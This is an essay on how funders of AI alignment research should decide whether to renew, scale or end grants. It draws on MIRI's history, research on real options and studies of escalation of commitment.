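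In its 2016 review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked for papers by newer staff for the first of these reasons. The budget figures also show that the grant decision was mostly about growth. MIRI expected $1.6–2 million from other sources that year, planned to spend $1.8–2 million, and had at least $2.4 million in reserve, so it could have carried on without the grant. Soares told Open Philanthropy that a budget of $3–4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones, and that MIRI would put any money beyond that into prizes for open technical questions. Every applicant for a larger grant should have to give a figure like this, because it shows where they expect hiring to stop being the best use of the money.

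The funder's advisors also thought that graduate students would be substantially more productive with a supervisor than without one. If so, the number of people able to supervise may limit a conceptual team's growth more than its budget does.

### Whether the work divides

An agenda is easier to scale when outsiders can take on parts of it. For example, more money would speed up ARC's work on well-specified estimation problems much more than it would its attempts to decide what counts as structure in a neural network.

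Some tasks can run in parallel but are better done in order. In the earlier example, checking whether a definition fits a trained network takes two months and fails 60% of the time, and proving the main theorem takes six months. A funder could pay a second pair of researchers to start on the theorem immediately and stop them if the definition fails. The project would then finish two months sooner in the 40% of cases where the definition passes, but the average cost would rise by about £20,000. That could be worth the money if time is short, but otherwise the funder should wait for the result of the check before hiring anyone.

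AI has made it harder to justify scaling a grant for work that divides easily into separate tasks. If a new hire could take on a question with a page of instructions, AI agents often could too. Anthropic's whole weak-supervision experiment cost about $18,000, while an extra researcher on the example grant costs £150,000. The funder should therefore ask whether the team has tried giving the work to AI. People who can improve the definitions are still worth hiring, but they are the hardest to find and assess.

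### Why stopping rules fail

Management researchers often call a staged investment a *real option*, by analogy with a financial option, which gives an investor the right, but not the duty, to buy something later. The first 18 months of an exploratory grant look like a real option. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) argues that the comparison holds only if the investor is able to stop investing. Splitting a large payment into small ones saves nothing if the investor makes all of them.

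Unlike the owner of a share option, a research funder usually has no market price to consult and no expiry date. The option's owner also can't change the value of the shares, whereas research keeps suggesting new things to try. If a team misses a target, the funder learns only that this team missed it with the time and money it had. A project can be shown to work if it succeeds, but no result can show that every possible version of it would fail, which Adner and Levinthal call the "impossibility of proving failure".

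Mathematics is a partial exception, because a counterexample refutes a conjecture. But it refutes only that conjecture, and the researchers can usually change a definition and carry on.

Suppose the two researchers find by the first gate that their theory of agents doesn't fit language models, and they propose applying it to groups of AI systems that trade with each other. At the next gate they propose applying it to robots. If the funder gives each version a fresh 20% chance of being workable, it will value the next 18 months at £625,000 every time and never end the grant. Each renewal looks sensible by itself, although none of the new directions was part of the case for the original grant.

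Closing a project also matters more to the people running it, who may lose their jobs, than to an executive who has many others. Managers at one technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally marked for closure but kept reprieving.

Their remedy is to limit in advance what a project may turn into, with milestones, strict deadlines and a narrow set of uses. They admit that strict rules could waste a discovery, because a project that fails at its original aim may have found something better. They think real options are better suited to investments with few possible directions, such as a factory abroad, than to open-ended research.

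### The replies

The same issue of the journal carried several responses. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, object that closing a project is only one way to use flexibility, since an investor can also shrink, delay or redirect it. They also argue that criteria fixed at the start reflect only what people knew then, so a good investor should revise them as the work goes on.

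One of their examples is a company team that wanted to offer services over Bluetooth, then a new wireless technology. Its original plan required a large, irreversible investment. With McGrath's help, the team switched to small markets where customers would pay to have an existing problem solved. The company later merged the venture into another business, which was easier because it had spent less. A single case described by the team's own adviser is weak evidence, but it shows that low early spending can make a later change of course less painful.

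McGrath and colleagues list other things that help organisations stop a project, including changing its champion, announcing a spending limit, keeping alternative investments available, making costs visible and making bad results less threatening. In a study they cite of the troubled baggage system at Denver's airport, only one part of backing out involved comparing the project's value with earlier expectations. The rest was management work, such as looking for alternatives and planning an exit.

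Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004) are more optimistic in *Real options pricing and organizations*. They suggest that organisations invent rules of thumb to counter their biases, since those that handle such investments badly suffer for it. This is less reassuring for grantmakers, because a foundation with a large endowment can handle its renewals badly for decades and survive. Zardkoohi's reply, *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment* (2004), fits this worry. It argues that people are likely to over-invest in failing projects mainly outside unregulated, profit-making organisations.

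Adner and Levinthal (2004) complain in their rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs*, that their critics treat a real trade-off as a problem of implementation. Adner and Levinthal are right about the trade-off, because a funder that lets criteria change freely will find it hard to end a grant, and one that never lets them change will abandon good ideas.

A funder can reduce the downside by deciding on the original agenda and the new proposal separately. If the theory fails its test on language models, the funder closes that agenda and records the result. The proposal about trading systems then competes with other applications, and the researchers get credit for the quality of their earlier work. The funder should support the proposal only if it would support the same one from another team with an equally good record. This lets the funder follow up on the discovery without treating it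 as making up for the failed test.

### Escalation of commitment

Psychologists call the tendency to put more into a failing course of action *escalation of commitment*. In the best-known experiment, Barry Staw's from 1976, participants played the finance chief of a struggling company and chose which of two divisions would get $10 million. They then learned how the divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between them. Other participants split only the $20 million, after learning that somebody else had made the first choice. People put far more money into a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

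A 2012 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies by Sleesman and colleagues found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. But direct attempts to repeat Staw's result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) gave a Polish version of the exercise to 425 people and analysed data from 365 of them, a sample 50% larger than Staw's. Participants put more money into the division that was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of replications, lists another attempt with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

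Staw asked the participants who made the first choice to justify it briefly, but Białek and colleagues left this step out of their replication. If defending a choice in writing is what makes people stick with it, grantmakers are at more risk of this than the failed replication suggests, because they write a justification for every grant.

None of this shows how often alignment funders renew grants for bad reasons. In the bandit experiments described earlier, people tended to make the opposite mistake and abandon a single uncertain option too soon. So a funder shouldn't correct for escalation by ending every doubtful grant. It can instead use its own records to compare renewal decisions made by the original grantmaker with those made by someone else.

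### Who should decide

Giving the second decision to someone who didn't make the first, as is usually advised, works only if the new person is more detached. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people who had not made the original choice but agreed with it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. In a small organisation where everyone discussed the first grant, changing the grantmaker may make little difference.

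*Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) reports that even a sense of connection to others can be enough to make people put more into someone else's failing decision. In one experiment, 55 students took over an investment from a previous decision-maker. Those who had first imagined that person's thoughts and feelings put more money into the failing division than those told to stay objective. A second experiment, with 54 students, had a similar result for the pay and holiday of an underperforming employee. In a third, 33 economics students invested more in the losing division after writing about a time they had worked with others than after writing about working alone. The samples are small, and two of the experiments used Staw's exercise, so the results need replication before anyone relies on them.

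Some evidence also supports keeping the same person. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker*, presented the first decision as a real option, with a later point at which to reassess. People who had made that first decision then took bad news more seriously and escalated less. The paper concludes that keeping the original decision-maker is better in such cases.

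A funder can get some of the benefit of both the original grantmaker's knowledge and an independent review. When making the first grant, the grantmaker writes down which results would count against the research agenda and when to look for them. When the review is due, a colleague who didn't support the grant reads the results and recommends a decision before hearing what the original grantmaker thinks. The original grantmaker then corrects any factual mistakes. If they still disagree, the head of the programme decides, and the file records both views.

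The colleague will need time to understand the work, and a review as long as Dewey's of MIRI would take two and a half weeks full-time. For the example grant, it might be enough to spend a day on each routine renewal and save the longer review for cases where the original grantmaker wants to scale up or override a missed milestone.

Asking the decision-maker to account for the choice may help less. An influential 1992 study of ways to reduce escalation found effects from holding people responsible for how they decide, but a replication listed in FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* did not find them. Culture may matter too. The National Academies describe a norm of "constructive confrontation" at ARPA-E, where staff can attack one another's ideas without fear of reprisal. Several former programme directors said the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. A funder could apply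 the same norm to renewals by assigning someone to argue for stopping.

### How MIRI ended its 2017 research

In 2017, MIRI began several new research directions alongside Agent Foundations, including a search for new foundations for AI systems that would be easier to align and would not depend on today's machine-learning methods. From 2018, it kept most of this work private by default. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* attributes this policy to concern about misuse.

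In December 2019, MIRI said it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he called the most exciting part of this work had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

Soares explained that they had lost hope in the 2017 research partly because it was moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. The announcement doesn't mention a refuted theorem or a failed experiment. MIRI's new working arrangements may also have contributed to the decision. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived and worked together in rural areas, and they reported shorter feedback cycles and more experiments on the questions that mattered most. MIRI called the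 move away from the 2017 research the biggest change of direction to come out of this.

The pace of the work relative to a deadline was therefore decisive, though no single result had been. At every gate, a funder can ask the team to estimate how long the rest of the agenda would take and how long it thinks it has. If the time needed keeps growing while the time available shrinks, the agenda may be failing even though the team truthfully reports steady progress.

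Outside funders had little chance to make this comparison. MIRI also published some research, including a new mathematical framework for thinking about agents and Vanessa Kosoy's work on reasoning when none of an agent's hypotheses is true, but it warned that this public work was not representative of its research as a whole. By the time of the announcement, MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. Large donors may have learned more in private, but anyone relying on published work could not have known whether the main project was succeeding.

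Secrecy can be justified if publishing would help people build dangerous systems. A funder can still ask for a confidential reader, as Open Philanthropy did for logical induction. The team could also write dated predictions, give them to a third party and open them when the funder next reviews the grant. The predictions would show whether the work had gone as expected without making the methods public.

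Flexible funding probably made it easier for MIRI to end the project. It still expected to spend $6–7.5 million in 2021, so it could do this without closing. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments. A team whose only grant pays for one agenda has more to lose by admitting failure.

### What a good ending includes

Soares gave three possible reasons for the failure: MIRI had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. A better team might succeed if the research had been done badly, and better tools might help if the problem was too hard, but neither would help if the theory was wrong. The announcement didn't establish which reason was right, and outsiders couldn't investigate because most of the work was private.

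The funder should pay for a written account of what failed before the team breaks up. The researchers should record the original question, the approaches they tried, how much effort went into each, and the simplest case they couldn't handle. They should also say which of the three explanations they find most likely, and why. A month of both researchers' time is worth paying for if the account has more than a one in six chance of saving somebody else a year of work costing £100,000. When the details are too dangerous to publish, the funder can keep a full version for later applicants and release a short summary.

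Funders should give notice long before the money runs out. Open Philanthropy's 2016 renewal conditions gave MIRI two to three years to respond or find other donors, which was much better notice than the Alignment Project's 30 working days.

An exit grant should last at least as long as the researchers need to find something else. A three-month grant could run out before they heard back about a new application to Coefficient Giving, given its planned pace. Six months for the two researchers would cost £100,000. HHMI gives its scientists two years of exit funding, but they run laboratories with their own staff.

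The net cost of an exit grant can be lower than it looks. Suppose r is 0.25 and the funder ends the grant at the third gate, after four and a half years without results. Six more months of full-time research would still be worth about £88,000. If the researchers spend half their time on it and the other half writing up and applying for jobs, the research is worth about £45,000. The net cost to the funder is then about £55,000, in return for the written account and a fairer deal for the people involved. Researchers are also more likely to admit that an agenda is failing if they know in advance that they will get this money.

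The record should end with what would make the funder reconsider the agenda. For example, if better AI tools raised r to 1, this agenda would be worth funding for about another 1.4 years. The funder might also reconsider if someone finds a way around the counterexample, or if an outside group uses the theory to make a correct and surprising prediction.

The condition should be something that people outside the team can observe. If the researchers' renewed optimism is enough to meet it, the agenda will end up on Adner and Levinthal's death row, officially closed but still receiving money. Once the condition is met, the team should submit a new application, and the funder should compare it with the others it could support.
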